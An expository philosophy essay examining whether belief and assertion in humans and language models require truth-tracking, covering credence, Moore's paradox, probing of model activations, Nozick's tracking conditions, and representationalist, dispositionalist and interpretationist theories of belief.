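# Does belief require a truth-tracking mechanism in brains and in language models?

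## Belief, assertion and language models: the background

A person asked to name Australia's capital might answer, "Canberra is the capital of Australia." A language model, a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how passages tend to continue, might give the same answer. The person ordinarily believes the sentence and asserts it by saying it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the model does either. They disagree about how language models work and about what belief and assertion are, in particular whether belief and assertion require some mechanism for telling true from false.

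### Belief and its degrees

A declarative sentence expresses a proposition, which is something true or false that a person can believe, imagine or assert. The German sentence "Canberra ist die Hauptstadt Australiens" expresses the same proposition as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Philosophers usually class belief as a propositional attitude, a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. Hope, fear and doubt are also propositional attitudes, and one person can hope for the same thing that another fears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), belief is roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. It need not involve reflection or conviction, and most examples are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that in everyday English "I believe that" often signals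 either strong, faith-like conviction or, somewhat paradoxically, uncertainty, but the philosophical term implies neither.

Belief differs from other attitudes largely in how it affects action and reasoning. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will, other things being equal, walk to the fridge, whereas someone who only imagines a beer there will not. Beliefs also serve as premises. Someone who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital and learns that the national parliament sits in the capital will conclude that parliament sits in Canberra.

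Only a few of a person's beliefs are in mind at any one time. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person is actively thinking it, and standing (or dispositional) the rest of the time. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia go for months without thinking about it, but still believe it. People also have tacit beliefs, which they have never considered but would accept at once because they follow so easily from what they already believe. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also tacitly believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Many people picture a standing belief as an item stored in memory and retrieved when needed, but some philosophers hold that it is only a readiness to act, speak and reason in certain ways.

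Beliefs also vary in strength. Philosophers usually represent this strength as a number from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). They call the number a credence or degree of belief, and often tie it to betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. How credence relates to plain belief is unsettled. A person with one ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright, with a lower credence, that their son is at school. If that description is coherent, belief cannot simply be credence above some threshold.

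### Assertion and the mere utterance of a sentence

To assert something is to claim that it is true, and a person can utter a declarative sentence without asserting it. The logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of an utterance from its force, the kind of act the speaker performs with that content. In a conditional such as "If Canberra is the capital of Australia, the embassies are there", the speaker utters the words "Canberra is the capital of Australia" without asserting them, and the sentence leaves open whether the speaker thinks they are true. The philosopher C. S. Peirce similarly held that people can affirm, deny, doubt, command or ask about the same proposition without changing it.

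J. L. Austin, the founder of the general theory of speech acts, distinguished three things that a speaker does at once: uttering meaningful words, performing an act in uttering them (such as asserting, asking, warning or promising), and affecting the hearer, for example by persuading or frightening them. A speaker can therefore assert something without convincing anyone. Austin also thought that acts of this kind require a hearer who recognizes what act is being performed, but that seems too strong for assertion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion*, Bill says that the station is closed without noticing that Lisa has already left the room. Bill has failed to tell Lisa anything, but he has arguably still asserted that the station is closed.

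A puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942 illustrates the link between assertion and belief. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, since it often rains without a given person's knowledge, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The standard explanation is that a speaker who asserts the first half represents herself as believing (or knowing) that it is raining, and then denies that belief in the second half. The clash disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud from a page. Assertion does not guarantee belief, however, because liars assert what they do not believe.

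Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models respond to this difference. They gave twelve models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", attributed them to a speaker called Robin, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. In one version, Robin made the statement sincerely. In another, a teacher had asked Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, and only the first half of the sentence was on the worksheet. The share of "yes" answers was on average 53 percentage points higher in the worksheet version when the models reasoned before answering, and 40 points higher when they did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points. The models' judgements therefore depended on the speech act as well as the wording. However, Zheng and colleagues thought the models' written reasoning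 suggested that they were recalling a known rule about Moore's paradox instead of working out what Robin believed. The experiment also tested only how models judge someone else's assertion, not whether their own outputs are assertions.

### How a language model produces a sentence

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the example of "strawberry", which may enter a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". They use it to explain why models, which receive tokens rather than individual letters, have struggled to count the letter r in that word.

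Given the text "The capital of Australia is", a language model converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer has two steps, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "is" can take in information from "capital" and "Australia". Then a small neural network transforms each vector separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They exist only while the model is processing a text, unlike its parameters, which are fixed in training and determine how the model computes.

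After the last layer, the model uses the last token's final vector to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In this case "Canberra" should receive a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The program picks a token, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Because each prediction is computed from the last token's final vector, information earlier in the text can affect the prediction only if it reaches that vector.

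These probabilities are not straightforwardly credences about Australia. Given the text "Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is", a good model will put a high probability on "Sydney", which is the right prediction about the text. If a model has degrees of belief, researchers must find them another way. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it could be used to predict the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models it could, and Smolin concluded that it is useful to describe such models as holding beliefs.

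Training sets the model's parameters. In the main phase, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text produces a fluent predictor. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) describes each possible setting of the parameters as a particular algorithm for computing next-token probabilities. In that sense, training searches among algorithms, and the goal of prediction does not by itself determine which one it finds.

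Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate alternative answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated answers, often using a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Another method rewards the model when its answer passes an automatic check, for example when its solution to a mathematical problem is correct. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that it is therefore often incorrect to say that current models learn only to predict the next token, although pre-training still accounted for most of the data and computation when they wrote.

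Which system one has in mind also matters. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, distinguishes the bare model, which only maps a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities, from the conversational assistant that developers build around it. The assistant adds a loop that generates whole replies and another that alternates between the user's turns and its own. Developers can also let it take images as input, consult web pages, run code, or use a robot's camera and limbs. Shanahan (2024) argues in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that talk of belief needs fewer caveats with each of these additions, because the system's behaviour depends more on what it finds out by interacting with the world.

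### Looking inside brains and models

Research on belief in the brain relies mainly on three kinds of evidence. The first, functional magnetic resonance imaging, measures changes in blood oxygen that lag behind the activity of neurons by several seconds. Researchers look for regions where the signal differs between conditions, such as when a person reads sentences they believe and sentences they disbelieve. A difference shows that activity in the region accompanies belief in that task, but not that belief depends on the region. Because most regions take part in many tasks, the same activity might reflect confidence, effort or familiarity. Lesion studies, which examine people with brain damage, come closer to showing dependence. If damage to one region impairs an ability and damage elsewhere does not, the region probably contributes to that ability. But injuries seldom follow anatomical boundaries,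 they can cut fibres that merely pass through the region, and the brain may reorganise afterwards. Electrical recordings from the scalp follow brain activity to the millisecond but locate it poorly. Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons, but only in small numbers of patients and at sites doctors chose for medical reasons.

The closest counterpart for language models is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe how one works when the property is truth. Researchers collect statements, label each as true or false, and feed them to the model. For each statement they record the activations at one layer, normally at the end of the sentence, since only there can the model have drawn on all of its words. The probe receives these numbers and nothing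 else, not even the text of the statement, and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version that number is

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the vector of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The test is whether the probe also works on statements outside its training set. Azaria and Mitchell, whose 2023 experiment Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt, used a more complex probe and 6,084 statements on six subjects, among them animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth.

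Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are considering. The two methods have similar limits. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information that predicts the labels, but that information might concern another property that happens to accompany truth in those statements, and the model might not use it. Researchers who study models have two advantages over those who study brains. They can record every activation, and they can change chosen activations and observe the effect on the output.

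### The dispute

Grzankowski and colleagues call the two camps on whether language models can believe or assert anything deflationists and inflationists. Deflationists deny that language models have mental states. In a well-known version of this view, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan argues that a bare model only predicts sequences and has no notion of truth or falsehood. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) adds that if models have any beliefs at all, these are about statistical correlations between tokens, because all of their training prepares them to predict tokens. Jakub Mácha, in *Language Without Propositions*, attributes models' fluent falsehoods to the lack of any internal representation of propositions as things that can be true or false. Inflationists hold that at least some talk of mental states in language models is accurate or appropriate,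 and many of them reply that arguing from what a model "only" does proves too much. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, remark that one could equally call the models mere number crunchers. Hussain and colleagues mockingly describe human beings as "just 'next-child producers'", after the evolutionary process that shaped them. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that brains also learn largely by prediction, in their case of the next sensory input. The bluntest version of the reply, the parity argument, is that a brain is only cells firing and nobody has found a mechanism for truth among them either, yet people still believe and assert things.

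## Four things "tracking the truth" can mean

According to the parity argument, nobody has found a mechanism for truth in the brain. Whether that is correct depends on what such a mechanism would do. Philosophers and computer scientists use "tracking the truth" to mean at least four things: that a system's states change with the facts, that it marks some claims as true and others as false, that it has processes that correct its errors, or that it understands that it can be wrong. Evidence that a brain or a language model does one of these things is not automatically evidence that it does another.

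### Covariation

A system's states covary with the facts if they change as the facts change, and would have been different had the facts been different. The reading of a working thermometer covaries with the temperature around it. The philosopher Robert Nozick built an account of knowledge on this idea. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), which abridges part of a book he published in 1981, he held that a person S knows a proposition p if p is true, S believes p, and two further conditions hold:

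- If p were false, S would not believe p.
- If p were true, S would believe p.

When both conditions hold, Nozick says that S's belief tracks the truth. These conditions concern only situations close to the actual one. Suppose Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes that it is a barn. Normally he would not have believed this if there had been no barn there, even if there are fake barns in another country. But if the district he is driving through is full of papier-mâché barns, one of them might have stood in the same field and fooled him. In that case his belief is true but does not track the truth, so on Nozick's account he does not know that he is looking at a barn.

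Nozick adds the second condition, which may look superfluous when p is true and S already believes it, because of the case of a man floating in a tank. The tank's operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is floating in a tank. The belief is true, and his being in the tank helps cause it. He would not have the belief if he were somewhere else. But the operators could just as easily have made him believe he was at home, so it is not true that if he were in the tank, he would believe he was. A fact can therefore cause a belief that does not covary with it.

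The conditions must also be restricted to the method by which someone forms a belief. Baumann, in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, repeats Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill or dead, others would have told her that he was well, and she would have believed them. She still seems to know that he is well, because she is looking at him. The conditions should therefore consider only what she would have believed by looking.

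Nozick proposed these conditions for knowledge, and they cannot be conditions on belief. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia believes p when p is false, so the first condition fails, as it does for every false belief. Some true beliefs also fail to meet the conditions. In an example Nozick takes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and still believes the dictator is dead, but he would have changed his mind if he had seen them.

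A theory of belief can therefore require covariation only of a believer's general capacities. For example, it might require that a creature's beliefs about its surroundings usually change when the surroundings change, while allowing any particular belief to be mistaken or lucky. This looser covariation comes in degrees and can cover many subjects or only one.

### Truth tags

Covariation is a relation between a system and the world outside it, whereas a truth tag is a mark inside the system. The tag is separate from a claim's content, records the claim as true or false, and affects later processing. Herrmann and Levinstein define the version they think researchers should look for in language models. By their definition, a model has an internal representation of truth if it can tag a sentence as true or false (or with some level of confidence) and uses the tag, along with other information,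 to work out what to output. So if a probe can read truth from a model's activations but the model never uses that information, the model has no truth tag.

A tag that marks a claim as true can also be wrong, and a system would still have tags even if most of them were wrong.

Truth tags can be dedicated or piecemeal. A dedicated tag is a single mark that records truth in the same way for every subject, whether the claim is about cities or numbers, while piecemeal tags record it differently for different subjects. For example, a firm's sales staff might colour unreliable figures red while its warehouse staff move them to a separate sheet. Both departments keep good figures apart from bad ones, and the firm can run well on the good ones, but no single search will find all the bad ones.

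Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, even without a single belief-like representation. They expect real models to fall between piecemeal and uniform tracking. They prefer a uniform representation partly because researchers who found one could use it to read a model's beliefs on subjects they had not tested. A dedicated tag would therefore be more useful to researchers, but that does not show that a believer needs one.

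### Regulation for truth

Regulation for truth concerns how a state arises and what can change it. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, describe a belief as regulated for truth because people form and keep it by responding to evidence and reasoning in ways designed to lead to the truth. They contrast believing with assuming. A lawyer may assume for the sake of argument that a witness is honest, and keep the assumption while it is useful, even after learning that the witness lied. If she believes that the witness is honest, the same news should weaken or end her belief.

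This regulation need not be deliberate or perfect. Shah and Velleman count automatic mechanisms such as perception, which gives people beliefs without any intention on their part. Because wishful thinking sometimes affects what people believe, they require only a responsiveness to evidence weak enough to leave room for other influences.

Shah and Velleman call the mechanisms that regulate belief "truth-tracking", which is easy to confuse with Nozick's use of the term. Suppose the man in the tank reasons carefully. He compares each new experience with earlier ones and gives up beliefs that conflict with the evidence, but the operators feed him experiences that are consistent and false. He regulates his beliefs as conscientiously as anyone could, and his methods would work well outside the tank, but hardly any of his beliefs about the outside world covary with the facts.

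### The concept of truth

A system has the concept of truth, in the sense intended here, if it grasps the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be. A system can correct errors without this concept. In *Consider the Source*, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) describe a simple kind of mind that does not distinguish the world from its own representation of the world. They suspect this is the ancestral condition of all animal minds. When new information makes old information obsolete, such a mind replaces the old with the new without representing the old as false, just as a computer does when it overwrites a memory register.

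The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that something can have beliefs only if it can recognise that a belief might be mistaken. Murphy's course notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with the hammer orchid, which male wasps try to mate with because part of it resembles a female wasp. A man taken in by a plant shaped like a woman could later realise his mistake, whereas the wasp, on Murphy's account, "just does what it does". Even if a wasp learned to avoid orchids, that alone would not show that it regarded its earlier behaviour as mistaken.

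### Five test cases

The metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat bends as the room warms, so its shape covaries with the temperature. The thermostat has none of the other three features. If someone holds a candle under the strip in a cold room, the thermostat will switch off the heating, and nothing in the device will detect the error. It adjusts the room's temperature to match a setting, but it doesn't correct its own reading when that reading differs from the room's temperature.

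A paper map covaries with the landscape only up to the date of the survey. If the river had run further east, the surveyors would have drawn it further east, but if the river moves after printing, the map stays the same. The surveyors may have checked their measurements several times, and their agency may issue corrections every year. In that case the agency, not the sheet of paper, regulates the map for truth, so whether the system counts as regulated for truth depends on whether it includes the agency.

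In a spreadsheet of sales figures, a column headed "verified" is a truth tag if something uses it, such as a formula that adds up only the rows marked "yes". Otherwise it is just more text. Even if a formula uses the column, the figures may still be wrong, because a careless clerk can type "yes" in every row. The spreadsheet would then have truth tags without covariation or regulation.

A dog hears its owner's car and runs to the door. On most days it would not have run if the owner had stayed away, so its expectation covaries with the owner's arrival. If a neighbour comes in instead, the dog soon stops waiting, which suggests that evidence can correct the expectation. But the dog may simply have replaced one expectation with another, without tagging the first as false or thinking of it as a mistake. Davidson would deny that it can do either.

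A scientist repeats a surprising measurement because she knows that a result can look right and still be wrong. She has the concept of truth and uses it to regulate her beliefs. Her conclusion may still fail to covary with the facts, for example if every sample came from the same contaminated batch. She may write "unconfirmed" next to the result in her notebook, but it would take experiments to find out whether her brain contains a comparable mark.

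| System | Covariation | Truth tag | Regulation for truth | Concept of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for temperature | No | No | No |
| Paper map | Up to the survey date | No | No | No |
| Spreadsheet with "verified" column | Not guaranteed | Yes, if formulas use it | No | No |
| Dog expecting its owner | Yes, for familiar events | Not needed to explain the behaviour | Yes, to a degree | Disputed |
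| Scientist checking a result | Usually | In her notes; in her brain, an open question | Yes | Yes |

A system can have covariation without a truth tag, like the thermostat, or a tag without covariation, like the spreadsheet. The dog appears to have regulation without a concept of truth. It is least clear whether anything could have the concept of truth without some kind of truth tag. Someone who thinks "I believed that the shop was open, but it was closed" has to remember the rejected claim without being guided by it. That seems to require some way of distinguishing the claim from those the person still accepts, though not necessarily a dedicated mark.

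### Does a believer need to mark its beliefs as true?

An argument by the philosopher Frank Ramsey seems to make truth tags unnecessary. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Ramsey held that putting "it is true that" in front of "Caesar was murdered" leaves the meaning unchanged, and that people add the extra words for emphasis or style. If Ramsey is right, the belief that it is true that Caesar was murdered has the same content as the belief that Caesar was murdered.

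The word "true" is harder to remove from "what she says is true", because that sentence does not specify what she says. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), Ramsey thought that ordinary English needs the word here, but that a language with variables for whole sentences would not. In such a language, the claim becomes "for all p, if she says that p, then p". The word is useful for talking about claims without stating them, but it adds nothing to the content of any particular belief.

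Cosmides and Tooby similarly argue that a mind uses the fewest resources when it leaves true information unmarked and simply uses whatever it has stored. Attaching a second piece of information to every fact to record that it is true would take more resources and be cumbersome. In the simple minds they describe, for information to be treated as true is just for it to be available for use.

This works as long as a system stores only what it believes. People also keep in mind claims they reject, doubt or are only considering, and Ramsey's point about the word "true" does not explain how these differ from beliefs. Adding the word to a claim's content cannot mark the difference, because a person can suppose that it is true that Caesar died in his bed without believing it. Ramsey described belief, disbelief and mere consideration as differing in the "feelings" that accompany the words in a person's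 mind, but he allowed readers to substitute other terms, such as acts of assertion and denial. The choice of term mattered less to him than the causes of these attitudes and, above all, their effects.

A system might be able to reject claims without any tag. Ramsey argued that disbelieving p and believing not-p are equivalent because they share many causes and effects. A system that rejects the claim that Caesar died in his bed could therefore store the claim that he did not. But this does not work for doubt or supposition. Someone wondering whether the shop is open believes neither that it is open nor that it is closed, and a system that stored either claim as an ordinary belief would have settled the question too early.

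Cosmides and Tooby give the example of Othello, who supposes that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful with Cassio and infers that Cassio has betrayed him. The inference is harmless while it remains within the supposition. If Othello stored the conclusion as a fact, he would treat Cassio as a traitor without any evidence. They propose that the human mind prevents this with "scope operators", markers such as "suppose that", "Clifford claims that" or "it is false that". These let a person draw inferences from a claim while keeping the results separate from their other beliefs. If Othello found evidence for the supposition, the restriction would lapse and the conclusion would join his other beliefs. On this account, the mind needs an explicit label of "true" only occasionally, to release a claim from such a restriction.

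Suppositions of this kind also guide action. In another of their examples, a hunter sees that a monkey could escape along a branch to the next tree. He supposes that the branch is gone, works out that the monkey would then be trapped, and breaks the branch before climbing. He could make this plan only because he can reason from something he doesn't believe, and because supposing it doesn't make him believe it.

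Cosmides and Tooby's case for scope operators rests mainly on what minds would need to reason in these ways. They also cite a 1991 experiment by Gerrig and Prentice in which people read a story containing false statements, such as "Most forms of mental illness are contagious", and then judged whether statements were true in the real world. The readers responded faster to statements that conflicted with what they already knew than to statements that agreed with it. Cosmides and Tooby take this as a sign that people store the conflicting statements separately. Even if they are right, separate storage would not show that people mark the statements as false, because a mind could keep fiction apart from fact by recording only where each claim came from.

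A system that entertains claims without believing them must treat them differently from its beliefs. It might mark only the claims it doesn't believe, hold suppositions in a temporary workspace, or use different methods for different subjects. A researcher who looked for a signal accompanying every belief could find nothing in the first kind of system. The researcher would do better to compare claims the system believes with claims it rejects, doubts or merely supposes.

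## What theories of belief require

Someone who supposes that the shop is open has the same proposition in mind as someone who believes it. Theories of belief disagree about what distinguishes belief from supposition, and therefore about which kinds of truth-tracking a believer needs.

### Belief as a stored representation

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation with the right content and the right role. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe such a state as one that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can have effects, and plays a certain part in how the system works. Philosophers often picture the role as a box. If a woman believes that the shop is open, the sentence "The shop is open" is in her belief box, and if she only wants it to be open, the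 same sentence is in her desire box. Saying that a representation is in her belief box means only that she reasons from it, acts on it and revises it in the ways typical of beliefs, not that it is in a particular place in her brain.

On this view, a believer does not need truth tags. Any arrangement that gives the representation the right role is enough. The arrangement Cosmides and Tooby propose, in which beliefs are left unmarked, therefore qualifies.

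Many representationalists do rely on covariation to explain why a representation is about dogs and not about something else. Roughly, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor answered that dogs cause it, or would cause it in the right conditions. This generally ties representations to the world while leaving room for mistakes. But desires and suppositions have content too, so this kind of covariation cannot be what makes a state a belief.

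The box picture also suggests that beliefs are separate items, which a person can gain or lose one at a time. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that this assumption belongs to common sense and might be false. They called it propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have content and cause behaviour and other beliefs. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

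Their second example concerns reasoning. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either fact is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that Clouseau drew this conclusion from one of these beliefs or from both, and that there is usually a right answer about which he used.

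Ramsey and colleagues then built a memory, Network A, in which such questions seem to have no answer. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two propositions that were not in the training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

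No part of Network A stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many connections, each of which contributes to many answers. The researchers also trained a Network B on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Adding a sentence to a list leaves the other sentences unchanged, but the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works like this, but concluded that if it does, people do not have beliefs as common sense conceives them, just as chemists found that there is no phlogiston.

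Network A sorts propositions into true and false, but it has no truth tag in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense because no later process uses its output. An output near 1 means "true" only because the researchers interpret it that way.

Several critics replied that the network might store its propositions separately in a way that a casual inspection would miss. A word processor scatters a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding such storage in the network would seriously undermine their argument, but left it to their critics to find it. The possibility is less remote for language models. Shanahan mentioned in 2022 that researchers already had techniques for editing the factual associations in a model's parameters, though this does not show that each fact is stored separately.

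Other critics suggested that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produced the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and every other proposition produced its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues objected that these patterns last only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas a standing belief, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, can last for years. The objection applies equally to a language model's activations, so a probe that reads them could at best find the counterpart of an occurrent belief.

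If the belief is instead the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern, it lasts. But all these dispositions depend on the same connections, so nobody can say that one was active on a given occasion while another was not. In Clouseau's case, his belief about the hotel could be active without his belief about the train, or the reverse. This difference matters only if beliefs must be separable in that way, and some philosophers deny that they must.

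### Belief as a pattern in what someone does

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be ready to act and react in certain ways. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* uses the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. These tendencies hold only when other things are equal. Someone who wants to repel a suitor might wear the dungarees because they are hideous.

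Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert's brain produces the extravert's behaviour, but the pattern of behaviour is what makes someone an extravert, so a creature with the same pattern but a very different brain would be just as extraverted. He imagines a case in which Trina believes the dungarees are hideous while Jordan, who has the same dispositions but an unfamiliar inner architecture, merely "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a word for what the two share, and he thinks "belief" is already that word.

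On a dispositional account, Network A's lack of separate parts does not rule out belief. When Henry forgets where the keys are, he loses a set of dispositions, such as the tendency to walk to the refrigerator when he needs the car. Schwitzgebel also points out that people can explain an action by a belief without supposing that a stored item caused it, much as they say that a glass broke because it was fragile. Clouseau's case is harder. He would have reached the same conclusion from the hotel if he had not known about the train, so asking what he would have concluded without that knowledge does not show which belief he used. A dispositionalist may have to accept that sometimes there is no fact about which belief a person used.

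For Schwitzgebel, the relevant dispositions include conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised or saying something silently to oneself. A system without consciousness would therefore be at best an in-between case of a believer. To set that issue aside, he introduces "belief*", which is belief minus any conscious side. A language model has it for a given claim if the model

- consistently affirms the claim when someone asks about it directly;
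- often affirms it when it bears on another question;
- rarely denies it or professes ignorance;
- draws its obvious consequences when they matter to an answer; and
- keeps these dispositions unless it receives new evidence against the claim.

The last condition is a modest form of regulation for truth. The list does not include an internal tag, and a false claim could meet every condition.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that models met the conditions for belief about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element lies two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and its answer began with iron and ended with cobalt. Models have become much more consistent since then. Smolin and Bryan Wilder gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked 16 questions about each case. The models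 had to judge, for instance, whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, or whether a particular player was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief per case, inferred from one kind of answer, correctly predicted the order of the other kind in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse.

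Smolin and Wilder's test comes from interpretationism, the view that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. An interpreter assumes that the system is rational and looks for beliefs and desires that would make sense of its behaviour. In Daniel Dennett's version, the interpreter begins with the beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and what it can perceive. David Lewis similarly held that the interpreter should attribute to people the beliefs their experience gives them reason to hold.

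Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret someone only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. Suppose an interpreter hears a stranger say the same word whenever rain starts. She can conclude that the word means "rain" only if she assumes that he is usually right about the weather. If he might be wrong about nearly everything, she could not work out what his words or beliefs were about. Davidson concluded that belief is "in its nature veridical" (quoted in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*), meaning that any single belief can be false, but most of a believer's beliefs about familiar things must be true.

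Interpretationists of this kind therefore require a believer's beliefs as a whole to covary with the facts, but they don't specify how a brain or a machine must achieve this. Smolin and Wilder's prediction test does not measure that covariation. A model that answered all 16 questions using the same badly mistaken estimate of a patient's risk would be just as predictable as one that used an accurate estimate.

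### The aim of belief

Bernard Williams wrote in *Deciding to Believe* that beliefs aim at truth, and he used this to explain why people cannot believe things at will. A man offered a large sum to believe that it is raining can say that it is, or carry an umbrella, but he cannot decide to believe it while he can see a clear sky. If he could, and knew that he could, he would have to consider the resulting state a belief even though he knew he had acquired it regardless of whether it was true.

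According to Ralph Wedgwood, a belief is correct if and only if the proposition believed is true. Someone who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital has made a mistake, but a novelist can imagine an Australia governed from Sydney without making one, because imagining has no such standard. We can infer little about mechanisms from this standard alone, since a state can be subject to a standard even if nothing in the system works to meet it. Wedgwood's principle also leaves open what makes a particular state subject to the standard.

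David Velleman argued that belief differs from imagining in how it is regulated. On his view, to believe a proposition is to treat it as true with the aim of doing so only if it is true, and either the person's intentions or automatic processes can supply that aim. He reached this view partly by considering pretend play. A child pretending to be an elephant swings an arm like a trunk because of what she imagines. Since imagining can move her to act much as believing would, Velleman argued that its effect on action cannot distinguish it from belief. But her imagining is not regulated for truth, so she goes on imagining a trunk although she can see that she has none.

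A representationalist can reply that belief and imagination do affect action differently, because belief guides action both inside and outside a pretence, while imagination guides it only inside. A child who serves mud pies at a pretend tea party does not swallow them, and she relies on her real beliefs to find the cups.

The two criteria usually pick out the same states, but not always. A mother may hire lawyers, quarrel with neighbours and plan her son's homecoming because she is convinced he is innocent, even though hardly any evidence could change her mind. Her conviction has the role of a belief in almost every part of her life, and most people would call it one. Someone who defines belief by regulation must therefore accept very weak regulation as sufficient, or say that her conviction comes from truth-regulating processes that are failing in this case.

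In their later joint paper, Shah and Velleman added an argument about deliberation. A person who asks herself whether to believe that the shop is open finds that she is asking whether it is open. But she can decide whether to imagine the shop open without considering whether it is. They attribute this difference to the concept of belief, since anyone who thinks of an attitude as a belief already applies the standard of truth to it. So a person needs a concept of truth to deliberate about what to believe, but not to form beliefs without deliberating, such as those that come from perception.

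### Belief and acceptance

Acceptance is harder to separate from belief than imagining is, because accepted claims guide serious action. In Michael Bratman's example, someone planning a building project takes it as settled that the costs will be at the top of the estimated range, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend offered a bet on the final cost, the planner would name a lower figure, so he accepts the high figure for planning but does not believe it.

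Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance partly by what changes them. What a person accepts can vary with what is at stake, while what she believes should change with the evidence and not with her practical situation. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes cannot tell whether a language model believes a claim or only accepts it. They start from four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like representation in a model: it should usually be accurate, cohere with the model's other such representations, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model in producing its output. An accepted claim also influences output, can come up in many subjects, and must be fairly coherent with other accepted claims. Many accepted claims are also true, though they need not be.

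If a probe's training data doesn't vary the stakes, a model that merely accepted the true sentences might produce the same activations as one that believed them. Friedman and Duede raise a related problem about people and systems with fragmented beliefs, so that a claim guides them in one setting but not in another. A single probing session could miss this fragmentation.

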